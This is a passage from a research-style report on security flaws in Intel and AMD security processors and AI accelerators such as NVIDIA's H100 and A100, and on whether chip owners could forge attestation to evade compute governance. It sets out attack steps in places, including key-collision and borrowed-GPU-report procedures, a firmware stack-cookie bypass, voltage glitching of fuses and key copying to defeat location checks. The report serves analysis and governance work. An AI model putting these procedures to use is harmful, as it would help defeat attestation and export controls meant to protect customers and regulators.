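| Fabricked, April 2026 | Interconnect routing | Hypervisor and BIOS | Yes | No | 61 (Milan) |
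| BreakFAST, May 2026 | Interconnect addresses | Hypervisor | Yes | No | 62 (Milan) |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, May 2026 | PSP boot ROM and fuses | Hypervisor, with write access to flash | No | Every VCEK, permanently | 62 (Milan) |
| Staleus, June 2026 | Cache coherence setting | Hypervisor | Yes | No | 43 (Genoa, November 2022) |

AMD launched Naples in June 2017, and researchers published the extraction of its CEK 26 months later, in August 2019. AMD launched Milan in March 2021, and by August researchers had used a voltage fault to extract its keys. The same voltage-fault technique worked on all three server generations. Researchers did not extract Milan's root seed with software alone until May 2026, 62 months after launch. How quickly researchers break a new chip therefore depends partly on how much of an older attack still works on it.

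The median time from launch to public disclosure in the table is 44 months. Figures like these make new products look safer than they are, because they leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. Turin launched in October 2024, so a flaw disclosed after the median time would not become public until June 2028.

### Google's review of the PSP

Outsiders found most of these flaws by reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its compiled form. Large customers can sometimes get better access. AMD (2022) credits security reviews with Google, Microsoft and Oracle with finding a batch of server flaws published in May 2022, and AMD's February 2026 server bulletin credits internal and third-party audits. CRN's *Intel* reports that a five-month joint review by Intel and Google of Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, found five flaws, one of which would have let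 an untrusted operator defeat TDX completely.

Google's review of Milan's PSP is the best documented. According to Forshaw (2022), AMD gave the reviewers its source code and production chips, and they found 19 issues, which AMD fixed. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw et al., 2022) describes how the reviewers looked for flaws.

One method was to write down rules the firmware must never break and then look for code that broke them. For example, the PSP must load a virtual machine's encryption key before it writes to that machine's memory. The command that delivers the customer's launch secret didn't check that the key was loaded. A hypervisor could deactivate the virtual machine just before the command ran, and the PSP would write the secret to memory in readable form.

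The reviewers also ran the PSP's cryptographic code on a PC, using a public set of edge-case tests and a tool that detects memory errors. This exposed an overflow in the function that checks RSA signatures. A fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of varied inputs, found several flaws the team already knew about and a new one that let a hypervisor create virtual machines sharing an encryption key.

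For hardware tests, the team used a programmable card that imitated a malicious device. The PSP keeps its record of a virtual machine in a guest context page, and the team found that it would accept a device's address as the location of that page. The device could then change the page's contents and switch on debugging. AMD's fix made the PSP check that the memory routing was locked and that addresses led to main memory.

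Four years after AMD's 2022 fix, Fabricked exploited unlocked routing settings, and BreakFAST exploited addresses that mapped to something other than main memory. The fix may have covered only some of the settings, or AMD may have lost part of it in later firmware.

The review also described how one unchecked write to the ownership table could defeat SEV-SNP, and how an attacker could misuse old encrypted data in a guest context page. The ETH Zurich attacks later relied on similar techniques. AMD had blocked the attack paths that Google found, but it still hadn't given the context page an integrity check of its own. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the firmware "meets a high security bar", which was a fair judgement of the code they had seen but didn't show how many flaws remained.

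### Published source code and old bulletins

On 30 August 2023, AMD (2023) announced that it had published source code for SEV so that customers could review it, though the release covered only parts of the PSP's firmware. Less than four months later, in December, AMD fixed two flaws in the SEV firmware that the researcher Tom Dohrmann had reported, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities*. One could expose leftover data from other virtual machines, and the other could give a virtual machine the wrong time.

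*All Your Secrets Belong to Us* (Dohrmann, 2024) presented three more serious flaws. The PSP can write anywhere in memory, so its firmware has to check the ownership table itself. Dohrmann compared the SEV commands and found that an older attestation command wrote its response without checking. A hypervisor could use this command to make the PSP write a fixed value over protected memory.

The attack uses this value to replace the secret from which the memory controllers derive a virtual machine's encryption key:

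1. The hypervisor starts the customer's virtual machine and overwrites its secret with known values.
2. It lets the machine run, records its encrypted memory, and shuts it down.
3. It starts its own virtual machine in the same place, with debugging allowed, and overwrites that machine's secret with the same values.
4. The two machines now have the same encryption key, so the PSP's debugging commands decrypt the customer's recorded memory.

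The second flaw was that the firmware checked who owned a memory area when the hypervisor first assigned it, but not when writing to it later. The hypervisor could take the memory back, use it for a guest context page, and make the PSP write random data over it. Dohrmann needed random data that both allowed debugging and pointed to another machine's key, and each attempt had about a 1 in 20 million chance of producing it. At 300 attempts a second, that takes about 18.5 hours on average, and the attacker can do it before the customer's machine starts. The third flaw allowed much the same attack as the first.

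Dohrmann mentions the source release but does not credit it with the discoveries. The release probably made this kind of comparison easier, and it did help Schlüter and Shinde, who used the code to work out why RMPocalypse succeeded.

Old security bulletins can also help attackers. Shen and Qin built MilanLaunchy from a flaw that AMD had disclosed four and a half years earlier, though they had to reconstruct the details from the firmware.

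Working out a flaw from its patch is likely to become easier. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, writes that AI is better at this than at finding and exploiting bugs in closed-source software. On an ordinary PC, the attacker then has to find machines without the patch, but on a security processor without rollback protection, someone with access to the flash chip can remove the patch and then exploit the flaw.

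### One mistake in both companies' chips

Intel and AMD design their security processors separately, but both use the Trusted Computing Group's reference code for the firmware TPM. Intel employees found a flaw in that code, CVE-2026-6726, and told the group. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) reports that the flaw affects Ryzen desktop processors from the 3000 to the 9000 series, as well as Threadripper and some EPYC models.

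Intel (2026) published its own advisory, SA-01372, on 11 August 2026. It lists ME firmware from version 11 to version 20, and server and low-power versions. Intel had hardened the ME since version 12 without removing the mistake.

The two companies describe the flaw differently. Intel calls it an incorrect type conversion that could let a privileged user manipulate data, and scores it 6.8. AMD describes a leak that could help an attacker falsify TPM keys, and scores it 8.5. Intel's advisory doesn't mention the TPM, so a reader has to match the CVE numbers to see that both companies are fixing the same code.

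A shared failure like this weakens the protection of using two suppliers. Suppose a customer trusts a result only if both an Intel TPM and an AMD TPM attest to it, and each TPM has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that both are flawed is 1% if the flaws are independent, but 10% if every flaw is in code they share.

Sharing code also has an advantage, since Intel's search led to a fix for AMD's chips. Most of AMD's fixed firmware had been available since at least May, three months before the public announcement.

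### From the chip company to the user

A fix for a security processor usually reaches its owner through the company that made the motherboard or server. Intel said after SA-00086 that it could not offer a generic update because manufacturers customise the ME's firmware. Researchers therefore often agree to delay publication while manufacturers prepare their updates:

| Flaw | Reported to the vendor | Published | Interval |
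|---|---|---|---|
| SA-00086 | 27 June 2017 | 20 November 2017 | 146 days |
| AMD firmware TPM overflow | 28 September 2017 | 3 January 2018 | 97 days |
| CTS Labs flaws | 12 March 2018 | 13 March 2018 | 1 day |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 228 days |
| MilanLaunchy | 6 January 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 126 days |

Giersfeld and colleagues agreed with AMD on a date for announcing BreakFAST publicly. According to AMD's bulletin, the company sent server manufacturers the fix for Turin on 26 November 2025, for Milan on 2 December and for Genoa on 15 December, between 61 and 80 days after the report. Manufacturers and cloud companies then had about five months before the announcement. Makers of embedded Turin systems got their fix on 13 April 2026, 29 days before the announcement. MilanLaunchy's embargo had a different purpose,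 because AMD had already released the relevant firmware in 2021.

A long embargo protects owners only if nobody works out the flaw from the fix. Once a manufacturer puts new firmware on its website, anyone can compare it with the old version. If AI makes that comparison easy, a five-month gap between the first fixes and the announcement could help attackers more than owners.

Cloud companies can often move faster than other owners. For Dohrmann's first two flaws, AMD offered either a full firmware package, which the owner has to write to the flash chip, or new SEV firmware that a running server can load. Google announced in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* on 5 August 2024 that it had already fixed Dohrmann's three later flaws on its servers. The server maker MiTAC Computing posted a notice about those flaws with the same date. The motherboard maker Gigabyte told customers that new BIOS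 versions "will be available".

Flaws are sometimes published before all the fixes are ready. When AMD published RMPocalypse in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that the fix for one embedded EPYC series was only planned. The platform firmware for Mior was also unreleased when The Hacker News described that attack in November 2026. AMD's dates track fixes only as far as the manufacturer, so they don't show when owners installed them.

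### Use by real attackers

Few public reports describe criminals or spies attacking security processors. Microsoft reported in June 2017 that PLATINUM, a group that spied on governments and other organisations in South and South-East Asia, was moving files through Intel's AMT. AMT handles this traffic below the operating system, so the traffic bypasses any firewall running on the PC. PLATINUM used a normal AMT feature, rather than a flaw, on networks it had already entered.

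In 2022, somebody leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware group. The security company Eclypsium found from the chats that Conti's developers had studied the ME as a way to reach the BIOS and System Management Mode, and had written test code. The chats did not show an attack on a victim.

Among the cases in the first table, the AMT login bypass has the clearest record of malicious use, because CISA lists it as a known exploited vulnerability. It is also the only one that an attacker can exploit with network access alone. Google Cloud said in August 2024 that it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited Dohrmann's three flaws.

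Criminals usually have easier ways to steal data, which probably explains much of the lack of evidence that these flaws have been exploited. But that lack is weak reassurance about attestation, because a forged report passes the customer's checks, and someone who extracts a key from their own chip leaves no trace on anyone else's server.

### What a count of advisories measures

In *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November 2026, covering more than 200 vulnerabilities, some not yet fixed. In February, SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) had counted more than 80 vulnerabilities in 25 advisories. The total more than doubled in nine months, although most of the chips in use were the same.

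The number of flaws published depends on how many exist, how hard people look for them and when the vendor announces them. The February total included 14 flaws in Athlon and Ryzen processors with CVE numbers from 2021 to 2025, so some probably went unpublished for years. The November total included many flaws in AMD's graphics products and critical ones in Intel's TDX software, so it is a poor measure of flaws in the ME or the PSP.

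More searching alone can greatly increase the number of flaws found. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. Only one of the November flaws was already under attack. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them, and Windows is very unlikely to have had eleven times as many flaws as a year earlier.

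There is less evidence that AI is finding flaws in security processors. Intel's advisory on CVE-2026-6726 credits Intel employees, AMD's BreakFAST bulletin credits three researchers, and neither mentions AI. If Childs is right that closed-source software is harder for AI, AI should find flaws in the PSP's published code sooner than in the ME's closed code. AMD's count of known flaws could then rise faster than Intel's even if its firmware were no worse, and a buyer who compared the counts would be penalising AMD for publishing code.

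## Security processors in AI accelerators and their own record

Researchers have studied the security processors in AI accelerators much less than the ME and the PSP. Most of the public detail concerns NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine and hides the work from the host. The mode relies on SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX to protect the virtual machine.

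### How NVIDIA's design works

NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware for its security processors and keeps most of it closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the H100's design from patents, NVIDIA's own talks and the messages that its partly open-source driver exchanges with the GPU. They describe three small processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set, and a group of copy engines:

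| Component | Main jobs |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Switches on confidential mode, produces attestation reports and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Encrypt and decrypt data as it leaves and enters protected memory |

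It is partly uncertain how the FSP and SEC2 divide their work. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP handles attestation and sets up confidential mode, but according to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues consider this uncertainty unimportant for security, since customers have to trust both processors. It would matter to anyone trying to work out what a single firmware flaw could expose.

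The GPU starts in this order:

1. The FSP's boot ROM checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip, made by Microchip, checks it too.
2. The driver gives the FSP the first part of the GSP's firmware, which the FSP copies and verifies.
3. That first part loads the GSP's main firmware and verifies it.
4. The GSP starts and agrees on a shared secret with the driver in the virtual machine. The two sides derive 44 keys from it, each for a particular channel and direction.

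Customers can't assume that the separate chip is present. During a shortage, NVIDIA offered versions of the A100 and several other cards from the previous generation, Ampere, without it. NVIDIA told customers that the root of trust inside the GPU should be enough for most of them.

NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses, and only SEC2 can read it. The GPU derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign attestation reports. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. This resembles DICE, the design that researchers recommended to AMD, because different firmware gets a different attestation key. But anyone who extracted the identity key could certify an attestation key for any firmware, so the identity key needs as much protection as AMD's root seed.

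To verify a report, the customer's software checks a chain of five certificates and queries NVIDIA to see whether any have been revoked. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It then checks the report's signature and compares the measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings with reference values from NVIDIA. Some customers leave this to a service, such as Intel's, which checks the CPU's report itself but sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA.

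The software fetches reference values for whichever firmware version the GPU reports. A match shows that the firmware is genuine, but an old version with a known flaw could also match unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the reference values for that version. Customers who want protection from rollback should also set a minimum version. NVIDIA's hardware also has some protection against rollback. On Ampere GPUs, the open-source driver reads firmware version counters from fuses.

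### AMD's Instinct and Google's TPUs

AMD's Instinct accelerators contain a PSP, and AMD writes its firmware. On Linux, the host's driver supplies firmware for the GPU's other controllers, and the PSP checks that firmware before the controllers run it. The flaws in EPYC and Ryzen chips are probably the closest evidence about Instinct's PSP, but the researchers who found them did not test Instinct cards.

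TweakPC's *AMD schweigt weiter zur Radeon-Lücke und verteilt trotzdem Updates* reported in October 2026 that manufacturers were releasing firmware updates to fix a security flaw in AMD's Radeon RX 7000 consumer graphics cards, while AMD kept the details secret. AMD said it deliberately releases firmware before disclosing a flaw so that users have time to install the update. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the flaw involves the PSP or has any bearing on Instinct.

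Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Titan, a security chip that checks startup firmware on its servers. It also runs most TPUs in its own data centres. For those TPUs, Google designs the chip, writes its security firmware and hosts it, so a customer who distrusts the host has no separate chip company to rely on. It is harder to find public information on how Instinct cards and TPUs store their keys, prevent rollback and prove their state to customers than on how the H100 does.

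### What the host can still see and change on an H100

In confidential mode, a firewall is supposed to keep the host out of the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the registers by reading a 16-megabyte range four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. Turning it on cut that to 0.02%, which left 1,042 readable locations. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether exposing any of these was dangerous.

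They also examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. All six pass through memory that the host can read and alter, so the data's security depends on encryption and signatures.

| Path | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | NVIDIA encrypts the contents but not the surrounding metadata, which an attacker could change to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
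| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time a transfer takes can reveal its approximate size |
| Reports of memory faults | The host can see when a fault occurs |
| Shared processor and GPU memory | Some of SEC2's command queues are unprotected, though its signature checks may stop altered commands |
| Wiping memory | The host can see the wiping commands and tamper with the signal that wiping has finished |
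| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Unknown, because the relevant software is closed |

The wiping signal is a particular concern, since a false one might cause the driver to proceed as if the GPU had erased data when it hadn't. However, the researchers did not read a customer's model or data, run their own code on a security processor, or extract a key. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues attribute the gaps to older software that NVIDIA has had to adapt piece by piece to a stricter threat model.

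The security company CENSUS tested attestation on Google Cloud machines that combined H100s with TDX and found that the core procedures worked as expected. This is useful evidence that the customer's checks work in normal use, but little evidence of how well the GPU protects its keys.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation raises another issue because customers can share the switches that connect GPUs. On Hopper, a customer who wanted several GPUs received a whole group and shared its connections with no one else. On the Blackwell B300, the host can divide a group among customers and manages the switches for all of them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that customers can check the GPUs' state but can't yet get attestation evidence for the program that manages the switches, its settings or the routes it has chosen.

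A malicious host could therefore change the routes without the report revealing it. This wouldn't necessarily expose the data, because Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Attacking the switches was not the aim of either paper, and neither establishes whether misrouted traffic could cause other harm.

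### The Tegra boot ROM

NVIDIA's best-known boot ROM flaw is in Tegra, a family of chips for consoles, cars and other devices. Temkin called it Fusée Gelée in *Vulnerability Disclosure*. In recovery mode, a Tegra chip's boot ROM accepts commands over USB. The sender could set how much data the ROM copied, so an attacker could use an oversized request to overwrite memory and take control.

The attacker's code then ran before the chip blocked access to its secrets, and could read keys in the fuses. Cyber Defense Magazine quotes Temkin's warning that this compromised each processor's entire root of trust. NVIDIA could not patch the ROM in chips it had already made. According to NVD's *CVE-2018-6242*, the flaw affects only some Tegra processors released before 2016, and an attacker needs access to the device's USB port and a way to force the device into recovery mode.

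Nintendo, whose Switch console uses a Tegra chip, responded by moving some startup checks to Falcon, a security controller on the same chip. Hobbyists defeated those checks too.

Tegra X2, which NVIDIA launched in 2016, also has a boot ROM flaw. Red Hot Cyber reports that a researcher used fault injection on a Magic Leap One headset to copy the chip's boot ROM, then found a serious flaw in its USB recovery mode. NVIDIA can't fix this flaw with an update either. These cases show that NVIDIA's boot ROMs have contained the same kinds of mistake as AMD's and Intel's, but not that its data-centre GPUs have these particular flaws. Exploiting the known flaws requires a USB recovery mode.

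### Falcon and the A100

NVIDIA also used Falcon controllers in its GPUs, and in 2026 researchers defeated the one in the A100's chip, the GA100. They worked mainly with the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card that contains the same chip with most of its memory and much of its computing power disabled. The card lost its main use when Ethereum stopped using mining. An earlier review of the card, *All GB/s without FLOPS*, had called a firmware bypass of these limits unlikely because NVIDIA signs the firmware.

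King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) describes a way around the signature requirement that Jon Pry of Arizona State University published in June 2026. The attack loads a genuine, signed NVIDIA program that checks the signatures of other firmware. The program copies the signature data from the host's memory without checking that it fits, so the host can overwrite memory on the controller.

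Falcon firmware has a stack cookie, a defence Intel also used in the ME. When a function ends, the firmware compares the cookie on the stack with a reference copy. NVIDIA's tools had placed the reference copy where an overflow that changed the cookie on the stack could also change the reference copy, and Falcon had no way to make that memory read-only. An attacker could overwrite both with the same value and pass the check. The host then gained Falcon's highest privileges and could lift the card's limits.

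*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk given in September, described how another team had read the encrypted firmware. NVIDIA ships each piece of firmware in a production version and a test version, which use different keys. NVIDIA used a weak encryption method that turns identical blocks of data into identical ciphertext, so the team could recognise empty space at the end of each block and use it to test guesses at the key. The test key was easy to guess. The team used the decrypted code to build an exploit for an overflow that is probably the same as Pry's, and could use 64 gigabytes of the card's memory.

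Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, went further with a voltage fault that lets the owner burn any fuse. Burning certain fuses on the GA100 removes restrictions, whereas on a secure chip it should only add them. Kate turned an 8-gigabyte card into one with 80 gigabytes and more active computing units than a retail A100. It ran one test 18% faster, though Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the speed comparison rests on that single benchmark. Kate informed NVIDIA before publishing. Popular AI (2026), in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*, reports that by December other owners had repeated the modification with a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a cheap microcontroller board.

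The results show that owners could remove limits the manufacturer had meant to be permanent. They are weaker evidence about attestation, because the A100 predates NVIDIA's confidential mode and Kate used the fault to unlock features rather than to recover secret keys. King of Computer Media warns that a flaw like Pry's could defeat the protections of the H100 and Blackwell, but reports no test on either. The H100 security processors that Gu and colleagues describe use RISC-V, so the Falcon exploit is unlikely to work on them unchanged.

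### TEE.fail and borrowed GPU reports

Attackers can also deceive a customer about a GPU without attacking the GPU. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the server's main processor. Their device sits between the processor and its DDR5 memory and records the traffic. It cost less than $1,000 to build, according to The Hacker News (2025).

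TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt that traffic, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. According to Intel (2025), this let the researchers build a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into likely values. They used it to extract attestation keys, including from fully updated Intel machines that Intel still classed as trustworthy.

A stolen processor key is enough to defeat the GPU's protection, because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. A dishonest cloud company could proceed like this:

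1. It extracts the attestation key from one Intel server in its possession.
2. It runs the customer's virtual machine without protection, and forges a processor report that says otherwise.
3. It borrows a report from a genuine GPU in confidential mode, which can be in another machine. If the customer sends a random number, the company passes it to that GPU.
4. The customer accepts both reports and sends the model, which the company can now read.

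The GPU report in this attack is genuine and its signature is valid. The researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or read its memory. A device like theirs would be hard to use on an H100, whose memory is inside the same package as the GPU.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel took the same position. As with AMD's endorsement keys, guarding the customer's own server doesn't help, because an attacker can take the key from another server.

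Physical access may not always be necessary. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior lets a malicious host forge SEV-SNP reports and a related attack, Skyfall, exposes data in protected virtual machines. A host that can forge the processor's report should be able to borrow a GPU report in much the same way, without breaking the GPU.

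Preventing this requires tying the two reports together, which is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine encryption with attestation. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's report while sending the client's data to a compromised machine.

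A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes how a verifier can report that a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs belong together. This would help against a host that combines genuine reports from different machines. It probably would not stop TEE.fail, because an attacker with the processor's key can forge the processor's side of the link.

### Safer languages and an open root of trust

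Newer designs try to prevent some of these mistakes. The RISC-V standard defines memory protection that lets the most privileged code make a region unreadable or read-only to other code. Falcon had no comparable way to protect its reference cookie. However, each chip designer decides whether to include this protection and how to use it.

Programming languages can prevent overflows more directly. NVIDIA has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language. Tools can prove mathematically that a SPARK program never writes outside the memory set aside for it. Rust, another memory-safe language, gets similar protection from its compiler and checks while the program runs. Either language would normally have stopped the overflows in Intel's startup module and AMD's firmware TPM.

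A safe language would not have caught Pry's overflow unless the programmers had specified how the hardware behaves. The Falcon program used direct memory access, so it wrote a few settings and separate hardware then copied the data. Ordinary analysis tools did not recognise those settings as a copy. A safe language also does not stop voltage faults or correct a flawed design. AMD could have written Milan's boot ROM in Rust and still signed the encrypted code instead of the code the PSP would run.

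Caliptra combines several of these ideas. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as a shared root of trust that companies can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. It has a RISC-V core, and its boot ROM and firmware are written in Rust. It measures the firmware a chip starts with and derives its identity keys as DICE does. Its hardware stores keys so that firmware can use them but not read them.

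Both the circuit design and the firmware are public, so researchers can look for mistakes before a company permanently builds the boot ROM into a chip. Outsiders could study the ME's and the PSP's boot ROMs only after extracting them from finished chips. However, a mistake in a shared design can affect several companies' products, as happened with the TPM code that Intel and AMD had in common.

Caliptra covers only part of a chip. A company that uses it still designs the fuses, power supply and internal connections, and usually adds closed firmware for other controllers. BadFuse and the ETH Zurich attacks exploited weaknesses in these surrounding parts. Some protection from physical attack is possible there too. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports AMD's announcement of tamper-resistant Versal chips in November 2026,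 but these are for embedded systems and are not Instinct accelerators.

### How closely outsiders have looked

Researchers have run their own code on the ME and the PSP and extracted keys from both. Google also had AMD's source code for its review. But Gu and colleagues could not observe the H100's security processors directly and had to infer their behaviour from the driver. CENSUS tested attestation from a customer's position, and the two Blackwell papers mainly measured performance. None of these four studies tried to extract a GPU's identity key, so they provide little evidence about how well NVIDIA protects it.

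The A100's history suggests that price affects how much scrutiny a chip gets. NVIDIA launched the A100 in May 2020, and Pry's paper appeared 73 months later. That interval is longer than in any of the fourteen Intel and AMD cases except the AMT login bypass. By then, hobbyists could buy the same chip on a second-hand mining card for a few hundred dollars.

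## Does the CPU record carry over to accelerators?

With so little direct evidence about accelerators' keys, a forecast has to start from other chips. The case for expecting the same trouble has four premises:

1. The security processors in accelerators share the features that failed in the ME and the PSP.
2. Flaws kept appearing in the ME and the PSP for as long as skilled people looked for them.
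3. When a chip has to report its location or use to a regulator, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time.
4. One extracted key can sign false reports until somebody revokes it.

If all four hold, regulators and customers should expect that forging reports from an accelerator generation will become possible while it is still in service. How many owners would forge them is a separate question, and the CPU record contains few known victims.

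### Shared features and safer code

An H100 resembles a PC in the ways that mattered for the ME and the PSP. Its small security processors run closed firmware that only NVIDIA can sign, start from a boot ROM and rely on an identity key in fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that NVIDIA puts between 10 and 40 small RISC-V cores on each GPU. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Petrie and Aarne want to add another processor, which would check how the owner uses the accelerator. They name the ME as an existing related processor, but note that it is closed and obfuscated.

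NVIDIA's use of SPARK is a good reason to doubt that the CPU record carries over to accelerators. Petrie and Aarne say the security logic on these cores appears to be formally verified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that the code follows certain rules.

A memory-safe language would normally have stopped only two of the fourteen major CPU cases since 2017: SA-00086, and the overlong table that let researchers run their own firmware on Naples. It might also have stopped some of the flaws in a third case, those found by CTS Labs. The other eleven came from logic errors, missing checks or hardware weaknesses. A formal proof can catch a missing check, but only if someone has specified the rule that the check should enforce. AMD's engineers, for instance, would have had to specify that nobody can burn the root seed's fuses after the chip leaves the factory.

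NVIDIA's firmware probably has fewer buffer overflows than the ME had in 2017. But NVIDIA's keys may not be much safer, because the 2021 voltage attack, CVE-2021-0146 and BadFuse all exposed permanent keys without an overflow.

### Whether vendors learn faster than attackers

Intel and AMD did learn from their mistakes. AMD introduced versioned keys 19 months after researchers published the extraction of its fixed ones, and Intel took away the startup module's power to create processes. These changes made the old attacks much harder to repeat, but researchers then found weaknesses elsewhere. Shen and Qin list three attacks on AMD's microcode, which is also part of SEV-SNP's trusted computing base:

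- CacheWarp (2024) used a faulty cache instruction to return parts of a protected virtual machine to an earlier state.
- EntrySign (2025) exploited weak cryptography in the update mechanism to load any microcode the attacker chose.
- StackWarp (2026) exploited poor coordination between logical cores to corrupt a virtual machine's data or redirect its programs.

AMD answered with updates that raised the security version number, so customers could check for the fixes. Giersfeld and colleagues consider interconnect attacks a systemic class of attack, and describe their own fixes for BreakFAST as a stopgap until AMD strengthens the architecture.

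*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to build AI rules into hardware, notes that the electron microscopes and ion beams attackers can use to inspect and alter chips are also getting cheaper. But smaller circuits and extra metal layers make it harder to find the right spot on a chip.

NVIDIA can learn from Intel's and AMD's mistakes, but Google's review of the PSP didn't prevent similar attacks on AMD's memory routing later.

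### A record made by a few teams

Two companies are a small sample, and the fourteen cases are less independent than they look. Positive Technologies reported three of them, ETH Zurich researchers four, and Buhren and various co-authors two. Without those three teams' research, the same ME and PSP chips would look much safer.

Evidence from other companies is mixed. NVIDIA's own Tegra and Falcon processors failed in similar ways. The best counterexamples are tamper-resistant security modules. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Both companies reveal little about their defences, so it is hard to know whether the modules are unusually strong or outsiders have hardly tested them.

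Suppose a chip has no known flaws because nobody outside the company can study it, and a regulator initially puts the chance that it has an exploitable flaw at 80%. If outsiders would have only a 2% chance of finding such a flaw, their finding nothing leaves the regulator's estimate at about 80%. If skilled teams had studied the chip closely enough to have a 90% chance of finding one, the same lack of results would lower the estimate to 29%.

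The H100 has been on sale since 2022 but is still little studied. Google's TPUs have been studied even less, because outsiders can rarely buy one. The Intel and AMD record can't be used to predict when somebody will break an accelerator, because that depends on who tries. But it does give a reason not to treat a lack of known vulnerabilities as evidence of security.

### When the owner is the attacker

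US export controls give some owners a motive to cheat. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to check that a chip is still in the country where its buyer promised to keep it. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies using its own key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly for Blackwell chips first.

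An owner who can copy the key can defeat this check by loading the key onto a second chip, leaving that chip near the landmark server to answer, and shipping the original abroad.

The best objection is that accelerators are expensive, have few buyers and are easy to track. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that physical attacks don't scale, because probing or editing thousands of chips one by one would cost too much even for a state. That is probably true of attacks that need an ion beam, but voltage faults are cheaper. Nobody has shown a voltage fault attack on an H100, but if one took about five hours per GPU, as on AMD's Milan CPUs with preparation included, attacking 1,000 GPUs would take one technician 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work.

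Tracking is the stronger part of the objection. Avellar and Grunewald propose a registry of chips and random recalls, in which an owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a specified chip to a site such as a US embassy. If an owner has smuggled out 100 of its 10,000 chips, a regulator that recalls 300 at random has about a 95% chance of recalling at least one of the missing chips. Copying the keys doesn't help the owner, who has to send the chip itself.

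Inspectors have to examine what they receive. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China.

Recalls are much less effective against an owner who extracts the key from one chip and keeps the chip. Only signs of tampering would then reveal the theft, and the owner could claim that the chip had broken. In a fleet of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year, and one more would not stand out. Requiring owners to hand in broken chips would make this claim harder to make.

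How far a registry helps therefore depends on how many chips the owner has to compromise:

| What the owner wants to do | Chips to compromise |
|---|---|
| Hide that chips have moved | Every chip that moves |
| Run chips without a required licence | Every unlicensed chip |
| Get around a limit on how many chips can work together | A few, to pass data between supposedly separate groups |
| Steal a customer's model | One may be enough |

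The table assumes physical attacks. If the owner finds a software flaw, the same program may work on the whole fleet.

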